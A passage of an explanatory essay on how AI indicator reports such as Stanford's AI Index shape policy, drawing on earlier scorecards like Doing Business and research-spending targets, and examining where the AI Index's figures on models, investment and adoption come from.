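# How AI indicator reports shape policy and what they leave out

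## What is an AI indicator report, and how can its numbers reach policy?

An AI indicator report describes the state of artificial intelligence in numbers that its publisher updates regularly, usually once a year. It might count the research papers that a country's scientists publish, the money that investors put into AI companies, or the laws that parliaments pass about the technology. Universities, consultancies, media companies and international organisations produce such reports. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* traces the genre to a 2017 article by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who called for a factual record of developments in the field. Stanford University published the first *AI Index* late that year, and its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) now runs it. The *AI Index* names policymakers first among its intended readers, ahead of researchers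 and journalists.

Ministers and legislators quote the numbers, but it is much harder to tell whether the numbers change what governments do.

### Indicators, indexes, rankings, dashboards and benchmarks

An indicator is a regularly updated number that stands for something harder to observe, as patents stand for inventiveness. Private investment is a common one in AI. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index, puts private AI investment in the United States at $285.9 billion for 2025. This figure becomes an indicator when a reader treats it as a sign of how strong the American AI industry is. That inference can be wrong, since investors may be paying high prices for companies that never meet expectations.

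A composite index is a single score made by rescaling, weighting and combining several indicators. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, which the OECD and the European Commission published in 2008, recommends the method for ideas that no single number covers, such as competitiveness. The *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) is one example. IMF economists rescale each indicator so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. They average the results within four areas (digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic openness, regulation) and then average the four areas. A country's score depends in small part on ordinary things such as its fixed telephone lines, which the IMF treats as a foundation for digital services, and the reliability of its post, which it takes as a sign of mature online commerce.

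A ranking orders countries or companies by an indicator or a composite index. In the 2025 edition of the Global AI Index, from the British company Tortoise Media and its newspaper The Observer, the United States came first, China second and Singapore third; Taiwan News reported that Taiwan came sixteenth of 93. Anyone can turn published scores into a ranking without the publisher's consent. The IMF advises readers to use its index to find areas for improvement and not to rank, because several of its components are surveys of people's perceptions. IndiaAI, an Indian government portal, still reported the release as a 72nd place for India.

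A dashboard is a public page, usually from a government or an international body, that shows several indicators without necessarily combining them. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy democracies, runs one on its OECD.AI Policy Observatory website, where visitors can view each data series separately. The term is used loosely, and *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge* (Melina, 2024) introduced the IMF's combined score to the public as a dashboard too.

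In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. SWE-bench, for instance, uses real bug reports from open-source software projects and scores a model by the share of bugs it fixes. Policy writers use the same word for any standard of comparison, including those for countries. Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026), of the British consultancy Oxford Insights, write that governments treat their index as "a key benchmark" of AI progress. "AI benchmarks" in a national strategy can therefore mean either tests of models or measures of countries.

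### The main reports

The ninth edition of the AI Index appeared on 13 April 2026. AIhub's *2026 AI Index Report released* (2026) lists its nine chapters, which range from research and development to public opinion. Despite its name, the report does not give countries an overall score. Stanford publishes those scores on a separate website, which *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (2025) documents.

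The OECD.AI Index is easily confused with the AI Index, a different publication. The OECD (2026) released it in February 2026 as a composite index of how far OECD members carry out the OECD Recommendation on AI, a non-binding agreement that governments adopted in 2019. On its website, the OECD says the index is "not intended as a country ranking".

Oxford Insights publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers 195 countries with 69 indicators and now measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Earlier editions measured only how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The IMF index covers 174 economies and measures how ready each is to adopt AI, regardless of who invents it. Tortoise's Global AI Index comes closest to a ranking of AI powers, with 108 indicators grouped under implementation, innovation and investment. Because these indexes measure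 different things, a country can do well on one and badly on another without either being wrong. A politician who cites "the AI rankings" is usually citing just one of them.

### Four routes from a number to a decision

A number can draw attention to a problem, become an official target, become a condition for funding or legal duties, or put pressure on a government through comparison with other governments. Each route produces different evidence, so evidence for one may be of little use in establishing the others.

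One way a number can reach policy is by drawing attention to a subject. A low score for AI skills might lead a cabinet to discuss them in a year when it otherwise would not have. Evidence of this would be minutes, hearing transcripts and early drafts in which the subject is absent before the number comes out and present afterwards, with someone giving the number as the reason for raising it. The score may not shape the response, though. A ministry could take up AI skills because of a score and then design its training programme from other material. *When Do Global Performance Assessments Influence Policy Behavior* (Parks and Masaki, 2017) measured the two effects separately, using a survey of 1,788 officials from 123 low- and middle-income countries and territories to assess how far each of 103 assessments had set the agenda and how far it had influenced the design of reforms. The survey's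 weakness is that it relies on officials' own accounts of what influenced them, and people are not especially good at judging this.

Official targets are an easy route to confirm, because governments publish them. *Are we ready for AI* (Levy Yeyati, 2025) cites Saudi Arabia's 2024 strategy for data and AI, which aims for the country to rank among the "top 15 countries globally in AI". The target's effect is less obvious. To show that it steers the government, one would need evidence that money, staff or deadlines follow the items in the index, preferably items the government had shown no interest in before.

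A number's effect on policy is easiest to trace when the number is part of a written condition. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, an aid agency that the US Congress created in 2004, has used a published scorecard of indicators to decide which poorer countries may compete for its grants. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk, and so places extra duties on its maker, once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Neither number comes from an AI indicator report, but both examples show the evidence to look for, which is a rule that specifies the number and different treatment for cases just above and just below the threshold. If two nearly identical countries fall on either side of it and only one can compete for a grant, the number caused the difference in treatment.

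Comparing countries can influence governments even without any rule or promise. *The Power of Global Performance Indicators* (Kelley and Simmons, 2019) argues that public, repeated ratings do this partly by framing an issue, but mostly by making governments worry about their own and their country's reputation. If so, governments that receive a grade should change the policies it covers more often than similar governments that receive none, and they should do so after the grade arrives. Kelley and Simmons ran a similar test in *Politics by Number* on the annual US report on human trafficking, and found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them. However, the US government does not choose the countries at random, so a country may enter the report when its officials are already paying attention to the problem.

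Rankings can also influence a government through people whose opinion it fears, such as investors. In a survey experiment, *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking shaped how professional investors saw investment opportunities. That gives a finance minister a fairly solid reason to care about the ranking. Parks and Masaki add that assessments had more influence when they compared countries explicitly and when the assessed governments could take part. Their explanation is that officials who take part can be more confident that a reform will raise the score.

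The first stage of this route is easy to find in AI. After the 2025 Global AI Index came out, Chiou Chyou-huey, who heads Taiwan's Industrial Development Administration, named low scores in talent, commercial ecosystem and development as the bottlenecks that keep Taiwan out of the top ten. The remark alone shows only that an official used the ranking to describe what Taiwan needs to fix. A budget or programme that followed from those scores would be evidence of influence.

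### Why a citation is weak evidence

Publishers like to point to the governments that cite them. Stanford HAI reports that high-level policymakers in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have referred to the AI Index. Such references are good evidence that people in government read the report, but poor evidence that it influenced their decisions. A minister who has already decided to spend more on AI may look for a number that supports the spending, or a speechwriter may add one afterwards. The OECD and European Commission handbook warns that people can misuse a composite index to support a policy they already want, particularly when its construction is unclear. Public references can also understate a report's influence, because officials may base a decision on a figure in an internal briefing that never appears in public.

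In a typical citation of an AI index, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in December 2025 that the country had climbed 14 places in a year, to 40th, in Oxford Insights' index (*+14 spots in a year*, 2025). The ministry was advertising progress it had already made, so the rank could not have caused the policies behind that progress. The climb is also an uncertain measure of progress, because Oxford Insights had changed both its question and its indicators for that edition.

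Nobody can observe what a government would have done without the number, but the order of events rules out some claims about its influence. Levy Yeyati argues that governments have begun to "invest for the index", and that the EU's good scores on indexes that reward regulatory foresight, including the IMF's, reinforced its ambition to regulate AI for the world through the AI Act. But the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, nearly three years before the IMF published its index, so at most the scores encouraged a policy that was well under way.

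If a government changed its plans after receiving a score, that would be stronger evidence that the score influenced policy, especially if the new policy matched the peculiarities of the index. A ministry that improves exactly the items an index covers, but not related problems of equal importance, has probably used the index's methodology to decide what to improve.

### Goodhart's law

Such behaviour affects the number as well as the policy. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar point about monetary policy in 1975.

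A telephone help line shows the mechanism. Suppose the managers notice that their best agents finish calls quickly, and begin to pay a bonus for short calls. Short calls used to be a fair sign of skill, but now an agent can earn the bonus by hanging up on anyone with a complicated problem. The average call gets shorter while more customers have to ring back. The recorded call times are accurate, but they are no longer a good measure of the service.

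For an indicator to be gamed, somebody needs a stake in the number and a way to change it without changing what it stands for. Targets, conditions and public comparison all create a stake, while a number that only draws attention to a problem creates much less of one. Some AI indicators are much easier to change in this way than others. Puerta Pereira lists both the capacity of a country's supercomputers and the presence of a national AI strategy among the contents of Stanford's Vibrancy Tool. Supercomputer capacity is expensive to raise by any means, but a government can supply a strategy by publishing a document. Levy Yeyati mentions that several Latin American countries have published such strategies, often in English, to gain visibility in indexes like Oxford Insights', even where the budgets for carrying them out were negligible. Levy Yeyati describes this evidence as anecdotal.

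## What did earlier scorecards of science and business do to policy?

Most AI rankings are less than ten years old, which is a short time in which to trace any effect on policy and its results. Governments have cited figures on research, engineers and business regulation for much longer, and researchers have had time to study the results.

### Science and Engineering Indicators

Like the AI Index, the American report *Science and Engineering Indicators* gathers many data series without combining them into one score. The National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, published the first edition in 1973 as *Science Indicators 1972*. According to an encyclopedia entry on the series, legislators wanted to know how federal money was affecting the health of American research, and the NSF already had a statistics office that could try to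 find out.

The law now requires the Board to send a new edition of the report to the president and Congress in every even-numbered year. An NSF office, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, compiles it under the Board's guidance. The requirement guarantees that lawmakers receive the figures, but nobody has to act on them.

In an older edition, the National Science Board explained that the series offers no policy options or recommendations and avoids strong claims about what its indicators mean, because its readers disagree about which indicators matter most. The Board still calls the series "policy-relevant, policy-neutral" in the preface to *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026), the summary volume of the latest edition. The best defence of this neutrality is probably that it lets political opponents argue from the same figures, whereas a report that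 recommended a bigger research budget would lose readers who opposed one.

Even neutral figures reach the public with an interpretation attached, sometimes by the Board itself. The National Science Board's *Indicators 2026* (2025) shows that a committee of the Board presented the first volume of the new edition in July 2025 with slides headed "Winning the Race for the Future". An earlier chair of the Board, Maria Zuber, called the shrinking American lead concerning, according to SSTI, an American non-profit that promotes technology-based economic development. In *U.S. Strengths in Science Persist, But China's Momentum Is Growing*, Agarwal presented the 2026 edition as new evidence that China is closing the gap. Agarwal was writing for the Association of American Universities, whose members receive a great deal of federal research money.

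Much of this concern rests on a small difference. The Board's 2026 summary gives an estimate that China overtook the United States in 2024 as the country that spends most on research and development (R&D), with $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion. The gap is under 2%, and it appears only after statisticians adjust the totals to make them comparable between countries. A slightly different adjustment could reverse the order. The estimate does support the claim that the two countries now spend about the same, which is a large change from 2000, but the claim repeated in headlines is that China has overtaken America.

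There is little evidence that the Indicators have changed a particular decision. Quality Magazine's *White House Releases Science and Engineering Indicators 2010 Report* says that when the White House released the 2010 edition, it remarked that several of the administration's policies were already addressing the challenges in the report, so that edition cannot have prompted them. The record best fits the view that the Indicators influence policy by drawing attention to an issue. The series has kept the comparison between American and foreign science in front of lawmakers for half a century, and people who want more money for research cite it.

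In its second report, the National Science Board warned that indicators could only supplement the experience and judgement of scientists, who had to take part in interpreting them. A more damaging criticism, noted in the encyclopedia entry, is that nobody gave the series a mandate to assess the social and economic impact of research. That impact was close to what the legislators had wanted to know, but it was much harder to measure than money, degrees and papers.

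In February 2025, a committee of the National Science Board met to vote on the outline of "Translation to Impact", a volume of its 2026 Indicators report (Riaz, 2025, *National Science Board Advances Indicators 2026 Report*). In the 2026 summary, "impact" means productivity, technology transfer, innovation, new businesses, production and trade. A new vaccine would therefore count mainly through its patents and sales, and the illness it prevents would have no obvious place.

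### Research spending as a share of GDP

Governments have turned one figure in the Indicators, research spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), into an official target. According to the 2026 summary, the ratio in 2024 was 3.4% in the United States, 2.7% in China and 2.1% in the European Union.

Earlier scorecards could compare countries' research spending only because statisticians had agreed on what to count. Governments had begun to collect research figures in the 1940s, partly to control spending and partly to decide how much was enough, but each country used its own definitions. In 1963 the members of the OECD adopted common standards in the *Frascati Manual*, named after the Italian town where experts had met to discuss it. University Affairs' *The Culture of Numbers* describes the manual's main statistic, gross expenditure on R&D, which adds together what industry, government,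 universities and non-profit organisations spend. The United Nations uses the ratio of this total to GDP to track one of its Sustainable Development Goals, according to Our World in Data.

The ratio is less exact than it looks. Its numerator combines several surveys with different questionnaires, and Canada's statistical office has conceded that the total "can only be approximately true". The office argues that such an estimate can still show trends. This is reasonable, but it justifies tracking the ratio over time more than ranking countries with similar ratios.

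The Canadian historian Benoît Godin studied the origins of such statistics for much of his career. Godin (2003), *The emergence of S&T indicators*, credits the OECD, rather than the American report, with first developing science and technology indicators. Godin (2009), *The Making of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy*, treats the frameworks behind science policy as narratives. Such narratives can influence what gets measured. If officials believe that research funding produces economic growth, funding is the natural thing to measure and increase.

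In March 2002 EU leaders agreed in Barcelona that research spending should approach 3% of GDP by 2010, with two-thirds of it coming from business. The share was then a little under 2%. The EU missed the target, carried it over into its strategy for 2020, missed it again and kept it for the present decade. The share is now 2.1%, so research spending would have to rise by over 40% to reach 3% at the current size of the economy.

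A large part of the explanation is that governments had set a target for spending that was mostly not their own. In the United States, business paid for 75% of research in 2024. European ministers can subsidise companies or give them tax breaks, but they cannot order them to do more research. They have even less control over GDP, the denominator of the ratio. If a country with a GDP of €1,000 billion spends €20 billion on research, its ratio is 2%. If a recession then shrinks GDP to €950 billion while research spending stays the same, the ratio rises to 2.1%, which brings the country closer to its target even though it is poorer.

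Canada chose an even harder target. Godin, in *Innovation Strategy's Most Difficult Challenge*, describes a federal strategy, published in 2002, that aimed to put the country among the top five for R&D performance by 2010 and to double the federal government's own investment in research. The government could decide its own spending, but Canada's ranking also depended on what Finland, Japan and other countries did, and the country did not reach the top five.

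This clearly shows that a number became a target, but it is weak evidence that the target worked. European research spending might have fallen without it, particularly after the 2008 financial crisis, and a research minister may find an agreed figure useful when arguing for a budget. Defenders can also say that no other measure of research effort covers so many countries over so long a period.

However, the ratio measures spending, not the quality of the research. It also covers more than the word "research" suggests, since two-thirds of American R&D in 2024 was experimental development, the late stage of turning knowledge into products. A country could reach 3% because its manufacturers spent more on designing next year's models, without any extra spending on basic science.

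### Counting engineers

Around 2005, American politicians and newspapers were comparing countries by their number of engineering graduates, though there was no common manual in use for counting them, as there was for research spending. The standard claim was that the United States produced about 70,000 engineers a year, India 350,000 and China 600,000. The National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the US government, and the Department of Education repeated the figures.

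Researchers at Duke University, led by Gary Gereffi and Vivek Wadhwa, tried to find out where the numbers came from by contacting more than 300 Chinese and Indian universities and obtaining data from ministries and industry bodies. *Framing the Engineering Outsourcing Debate* summarises their first results, which showed that the Asian totals included graduates of three-year programmes and diploma holders, while the American total covered only accredited four-year engineering degrees.

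The team's *Where the Engineers Are*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2007, gave fuller figures. Chinese provinces reported to the education ministry by different standards, and a motor mechanic could count as an engineer. Almost half of the degrees the ministry reported took only two or three years. The Indian figures included many computing jobs that Americans would not call engineering. The team therefore counted four-year degrees in engineering, computer science and information technology for all three countries, which nearly doubled the American number.

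| Country | Figure in common use | Duke recount, latest year |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 70,000 | 133,854 |
| India | 350,000 | 170,000 |
| China | 600,000 | 361,270 or 517,225, depending on the source |

The researchers distrusted both Chinese figures but thought the lower one was closer to the truth. Even by the higher figure, China had fewer graduates per person than the United States, because its population was more than four times as large.

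No version of the count measured the quality of the degrees. Chinese engineering enrolment had grown by more than 140% in five years under a government policy of mass education, while the number of technical schools fell from 4,098 to 2,884 and their staff shrank by 24%, so classes got bigger. Multinational companies told the team they were comfortable hiring from only 10 to 15 Chinese universities. This is Goodhart's law at an early stage. The Chinese government wanted more graduates and got them, but a degree became a weaker sign of engineering ability.

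The figures caught politicians' attention. In November 2005 Democrats in the House of Representatives proposed an Innovation Agenda that called for 100,000 more engineers and scientists. In August 2007 Congress passed the America COMPETES Act, which authorised larger budgets for the NSF and other research agencies and more support for science teaching. By then the Duke team's first recount had been public for more than a year and a half. If the case for the Act had depended on the engineering figures, the correction would probably have weakened it. Congress may have had plenty of other reasons to spend more on science, or the correction may have received less attention than the original alarming figures. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, so it would be a mistake to credit the Act to the graduate counts.

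Gereffi and Wadhwa concluded from their recount that the United States had no shortage of engineers. Other researchers disputed this. Arie Lewin, who worked on a rival study at Duke, told BusinessWeek that high salaries for highly skilled people pointed to intense demand, and that counts of bachelor's degrees are a bad measure because so many graduates go into other careers. Wadhwa replied that 57% of the companies in his team's survey did not insist on a four-year degree. But the recount had left out two- and three-year graduates, and if employers hire them as engineers, a count of four-year degrees is too narrow for at least some purposes.

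The alarmists were also partly right about the direction of change, and their wrong number drew attention to a real trend. The Duke team itself found that China was quickly pulling ahead in engineering PhDs. According to the Board's 2026 summary, China awarded 53,000 science and engineering doctorates in 2022, and the United States awarded 45,000 in 2023.

### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank, a development lender owned by its member governments, began publishing *Doing Business* in 2003. For each country, its staff recorded what the rules required of a standard small or medium-sized company, such as how many procedures, how many days and how much money it would need to register. Any policy that cut the time or cost improved the score. The first report had five indicators for 133 countries, and the last, for 2020, had twelve for 190.

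The Bank added the ranking on purpose. Its staff wrote in 2005 that a single rank was easy for politicians and journalists to understand, and that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." The Bank put data online in 2002, printed lists of the best and worst performers in 2005 and ranked every country from 2006.

Doshi and colleagues asked whether governments really changed their rules in order to climb the ranking. They first collected 51 English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries on the ranking. For half of the countries, an official had committed the government to a particular rank. Russia, for example, was to rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018. Indonesia's land minister said that one regulation was a response to the Bank's survey. Such statements are much more specific than the usual citation.

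More than 50 countries had reform committees that used the Bank's data. Between 2007 and 2014 these countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, against 1.2 in the others, and climbed 11 places in the ranking while the others fell 13. They gained roughly one place from each reform, against half a place for the others. Doshi and colleagues take this as a sign that the committees chose reforms strategically, but countries with committees might also have been more determined or more competent. The researchers did not know when the committees began, so they could not compare the same country before and after.

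Doshi and colleagues also tested whether reform sped up when the full ranking appeared in 2006, using four measures of how hard it is to start a business: the minimum capital, the cost, the number of procedures and the number of days. All four fell faster after 2006, but they had already been falling. After allowing for a steady downward trend, the researchers detected an effect of the ranking only on cost and procedures. The effects were small, about 5% for cost and 2% for procedures in a year, and of borderline statistical significance. The Bank had introduced its scoring gradually, which made a sharp break unlikely, so the ranking may have had a larger effect, though this test doesn't show one.

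In the same study's survey experiment, Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals four facts about an unnamed emerging economy: its growth, inflation, unemployment and income per head. One group saw nothing else, a second also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, and a third read that it ranked 130th. On a seven-point scale, the second group rated their likelihood of recommending investment about 1.1 points higher than the third group did.

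Most of that gap arose because a bad rank put investors off. Investors who saw a rank of 130th were about one point less keen than those who saw no rank, though the difference shrank to 0.6 and became statistically doubtful after adjustment for their experience, industry and similar factors. Those who saw a rank of 30th were hardly keener than those who saw none. If real investors behave like this, a government near the bottom has a reason to improve its rank, but a good rank may help little more than no rank. Doshi and colleagues emphasise that the experiment did not test whether investors actually move their money.

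India offers the most convincing evidence, because the ranking's influence is visible in the content of its policies. Narendra Modi became prime minister in 2014 and promised to lift the country from around 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. About a month after he announced the plan, the industry department published 46 proposals that matched the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government adopted many of them, and cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one. It then scored the Indian states on a 98-point plan of their own, and Modi's ministers used the results against political opponents. Officials also lobbied the Bank for a better score. Doshi and colleagues think Modi would have been a reformer in any case, but that much of the content of the reforms came from the index. The close match between the proposals and the index supports this view well.

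*Doing Business* influenced policy through comparisons between countries and through official targets. For some poorer countries it also worked through grant conditions, because the Millennium Challenge Corporation used some of the World Bank's indicators in awarding its grants.

#### What the ranking missed

A ranking that changes laws can do harm if it measures the wrong things. The Bank recorded rules as written, and one comparison with its own surveys of firms found that these rules were largely unrelated to what businesses experienced. In some countries ranked low for construction permits, companies got their permits faster than companies in countries ranked high. Trade unions objected that the index treated protections for workers as a burden, and the Bank eventually removed the labour component from the ranking, so countries were no longer penalised for protecting workers but got no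 credit for it either.

A country's tax ranking can depend on whose viewpoint the index takes. The Bretton Woods Project's *Doing Business 2019* (2018), a critique from a British group that monitors the World Bank, points out that Oman lost marks for raising its corporate income tax while Cyprus gained them for abolishing a property tax. Singapore, Bahrain and Mauritius ranked near the top for tax in *Doing Business* but near the bottom of the tax section of an inequality index from the charity Oxfam. These rankings are compatible because *Doing Business* measures what a tax costs a company, while Oxfam's index measures who bears the burden.

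The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group tested whether better scores led to better economies. *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* covers 676 projects, worth $15.5 billion, that drew on the indicators between 2010 and 2020. It found the ranking strongly motivating, but had trouble finding any systematic relationship between changes in the indicators and growth, employment, foreign investment, trade or productivity. Some reforms were associated with good results in the wider research literature. For example, easier customs procedures went with more trade. Country strategies met their *Doing Business* objectives 74% of the time, but only 45% of them also showed improvements in the indicators, so the reforms and the scores were loosely connected.

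Defenders had serious answers. According to the Independent Evaluation Group, staff who used the indicators in their work were overwhelmingly favourable. The indicators' order of priorities also agreed fairly well with surveys of firms on the subjects that both covered. In several countries, agencies that governments had set up to improve their ranking later took on wider reforms. The economist Steve Hanke, of the libertarian Cato Institute, opposed a Chinese-led effort to remove the ranks, arguing that the report would be useless as a policy tool without them. He was probably right, because so much of the report's influence came from competition.

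#### How it ended

The same influence gave governments a reason to care about the data as well as the reforms. In June 2020 staff reported irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, and the World Bank paused publication. Its *Statement December 16, 2020* (2020) announced corrections for China in the 2018 edition and for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan in the 2020 edition. China moved from 78th to 85th, a small change in a table of 190 countries.

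The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine how the improper changes had come about (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021, *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*). China's government had been unhappy with its rank, and the Bank had been asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. According to Devex's *The World Bank's Doing Business scandal*, the investigators found that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over the matter and approved changes to China's scores that could be defended as differences of expert opinion. Georgieva, who by then headed the IMF, rejected the findings, and the IMF's board kept her in the post after a review.

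China could rise in the Doing Business rankings without anyone inventing a number, because the index relied on many judgement calls and people could settle several doubtful cases in China's favour. Paul Romer, a former chief economist of the World Bank, writes in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that the affair confirmed his earlier concern about how easily people could manipulate the rankings.

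On 16 September 2021 the World Bank (2021) announced that it was discontinuing the report. The evaluators had just finished a draft that recommended keeping the indicators to start conversations with governments, provided other analysis confirmed the priorities. They rewrote their recommendations as general lessons, and the Independent Evaluation Group now advises the Bank to avoid using global indicators of this type as explicit reform objectives. The Bank's successor report, *Business Ready*, began in 2024. It draws on surveys of firms as well as readings of laws, and scores regulations, public services and actual efficiency separately.

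## What does the Stanford AI Index count, and who supplies the numbers?

A small university team compiles Stanford's AI Index each year from figures that companies, research groups and pollsters have already produced. To find out what one of those figures means, a reader usually has to go back to whoever supplied it. The World Bank, by contrast, chose the questions for *Doing Business*, gathered the answers and calculated the scores itself.

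### Origins, governance and money

The AI Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, which Stanford launched in 2014. AI100 asks a panel of experts to assess the state of AI roughly every five years, and plans to do so for a century. The index supplies figures for the years between panels.

The latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, has 384 pages of main text. Its nine chapters cover research and development, technical performance, responsible AI (which includes fairness, privacy and safety), the economy, science, medicine, education, policy and governance, and public opinion. Science and medicine have separate chapters for the first time. Stanford HAI developed the science chapter with Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation co-founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt.

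Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California and Raymond Perrault of SRI International, a non-profit research institute, co-chair the eighteen-member steering committee. Most members work at universities, but five list a company: Jack Clark (Anthropic, which makes the Claude models), James Manyika (Google), Juan Carlos Niebles (Salesforce), Yoav Shoham (AI21 Labs) and Terah Lyons (JPMorgan Chase). All of these companies except JPMorgan Chase sell AI models or software. Such members can be useful because they know which figures in the field are meaningful, and membership alone is not evidence of bias. Still, people from Anthropic and Google help oversee a report that compares their companies' products with those of rivals.

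Committee members also supply some of the findings. One of the report's headline figures, that generative AI is worth $172 billion a year to American consumers, comes from a study by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a committee member, and colleagues. They asked people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. The economy chapter names the study, but the summary at the front gives the figure without a source.

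Stanford HAI prints its supporting partners' logos but not how much they gave, so a reader cannot work out how much of the budget comes from AI companies. On the web page for the edition, *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), it promises "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data and invites gifts to support the work.

### The suppliers

The seven staff and researchers who prepare the report are far too few to survey the world's companies or count job advertisements worldwide. Stanford HAI thanks seven organisations for providing data.

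| Supplier | What it supplies | Where the data come from |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research group | AI models by country and developer; AI companies' revenue and computing costs | Papers, press releases, news and its own estimates |
| Quid, a data-analysis company | Investment in AI companies | Two commercial databases of companies |
| McKinsey, a consultancy | Use of AI by organisations | Its own online survey |
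| LinkedIn, a professional network | AI hiring and skills | Its members' profiles |
| Lightcast, a labour-market analyst | Demand for AI skills | Job advertisements on more than 51,000 websites |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | Open-source AI projects | Public projects on its own site |
| Zeki, a talent tracker | Where AI researchers work and move | Public career records |

Microsoft sells AI and also owns LinkedIn and GitHub, which supply the report's figures on hiring and open-source software. Its AI Economy Institute provides the report's country-by-country estimates of how many people use AI.

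A data supplier's technical rules can shape a headline even when the supplier has no interest in the result. The report's summary warns that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year. These figures imply a fall of about 45% up to 2024, so the warning depends mostly on a single year's data. Zeki, the supplier of these figures, infers moves from career records, which people often update late. If a record gives no end date for someone's latest job, Zeki assumes that the person still lives in the same place. A researcher who moved to America in late 2025 and has not yet updated their profile would still count as living abroad. Zeki smooths the series over twelve months to reduce this problem, but part of the recent fall may disappear once people update their records.

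### Notable models by country

According to the report, the United States released 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China released 35. Epoch AI decides what is notable, and Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets out the rules. A model first needs reliable documentation, and its developers must actually have trained it. It then has to pass any one of six tests:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost above $1 million, or above 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far if that is higher;
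- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance of its time, usually on a recognised benchmark;
- comparable historical importance;
- the judgement of Epoch AI's staff that it is as notable as models that pass the other tests.

Stanford HAI's description mentions only citations, historical importance and the state of the art. Epoch AI's own pages are inconsistent about the citation test. Its *Epoch Database Guide* used a threshold of 1,000 citations in 2024, and *AI Models*, its data download page, still does.

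The citation test matters little for new models, which have not had time to collect thousands of citations. A model from 2025 would normally qualify through its cost, its users or its benchmark results, and large companies have an advantage in all three. This is probably part of why companies working alone produced 93 of the 102 models from 2025 and universities working alone produced two.

Epoch AI says its list covers language and vision models best and specialised fields such as audio less well. When a developer releases several sizes of one model, Epoch AI gives preference to the version that used the most computing power. It adds prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

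This delay changes the published totals. The first version of Stanford HAI's chapter *Research and Development* (2026) used a copy of the list from 12 February 2026 and counted 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025. The revised version uses a copy from 22 April and counts 59 American and 35 Chinese models. South Korea's count rose from five to eight, and the world total from 95 to 102. The charts give 98 for 2024, so the revision turned a small fall into a small rise, but the revised text still reports a fall.

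Comparing editions is even riskier. A summary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites 61 American models and 15 Chinese models for 2023, and 40 and 15 for 2024. The 2026 chapter reports that output fell in every major region, yet its first figure for American models is 50, which looks like growth from 40. By then, Epoch AI's list must have contained more than 50 American models for 2024.

The country figures in the revised chart also add up to 107 models, although there were only 102, because the chart counts a model twice if its authors work in two countries.

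The ratio between the two leaders is more stable than either count. The United States had about 1.7 times as many notable models as China in both versions of the chapter, which supports the claim that it leads. But the "59" that a minister might quote depends on the week when somebody copied the list.

### Private investment

The AI Index reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States in 2025, 23 times the $12.4 billion it reports for China. These figures come from Quid, which searches more than eight million company profiles for the phrases "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" and "deep learning". It keeps the companies that have raised more than $1.5 million, then adds up their private financing, such as venture capital.

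This method measures what investors pay for stakes in companies that describe themselves in AI-related terms. It leaves out what established companies spend from their own income, such as most of the more than $150 billion that Google put into data centres and other capital projects in 2025. A few deals also dominate the total. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, raised $40 billion in March 2025, more than three times China's figure for the whole year.

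Stanford HAI cautions that Quid's figures leave out China's government guidance funds, which the state sets up to earn a return while pursuing its strategic priorities. Researchers have estimated that these funds put $912 billion into all industries between 2000 and 2023, including $184 billion into AI companies. The AI Index concludes that private investment figures alone probably understate how much capital China directs toward AI.

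As a rough estimate, spreading the $184 billion evenly over 24 years adds about $7.7 billion a year to China's private total, which brings it to about $20 billion and cuts the American lead from 23 times to 14. The even spread is unrealistic, since the funds probably invested much more in AI in later years. The report's timeline also lists a $138 billion state venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies, which China announced in March 2025. Some state money may already be in Quid's data, though, because they include minority stakes that governments hold. The caveat makes the size of the American lead very uncertain, but reversing the order would take far more state money than these estimates suggest.

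The report includes this warning, but people who repeat its figures often leave it out. Stanford's short summary, *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026), keeps the warning but omits the $184 billion estimate. The Decoder's news article *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026) gives the 23-fold difference without mentioning state funds.

### Adoption by organisations and people

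The report's summary states that "organizational adoption reached 88%". The figure comes from McKinsey, which surveyed 1,993 people in 105 countries online in June and July 2025. It is the share who said their organisation used AI in at least one business function, up from 78% a year earlier. McKinsey weighted the answers by each country's share of the world economy.

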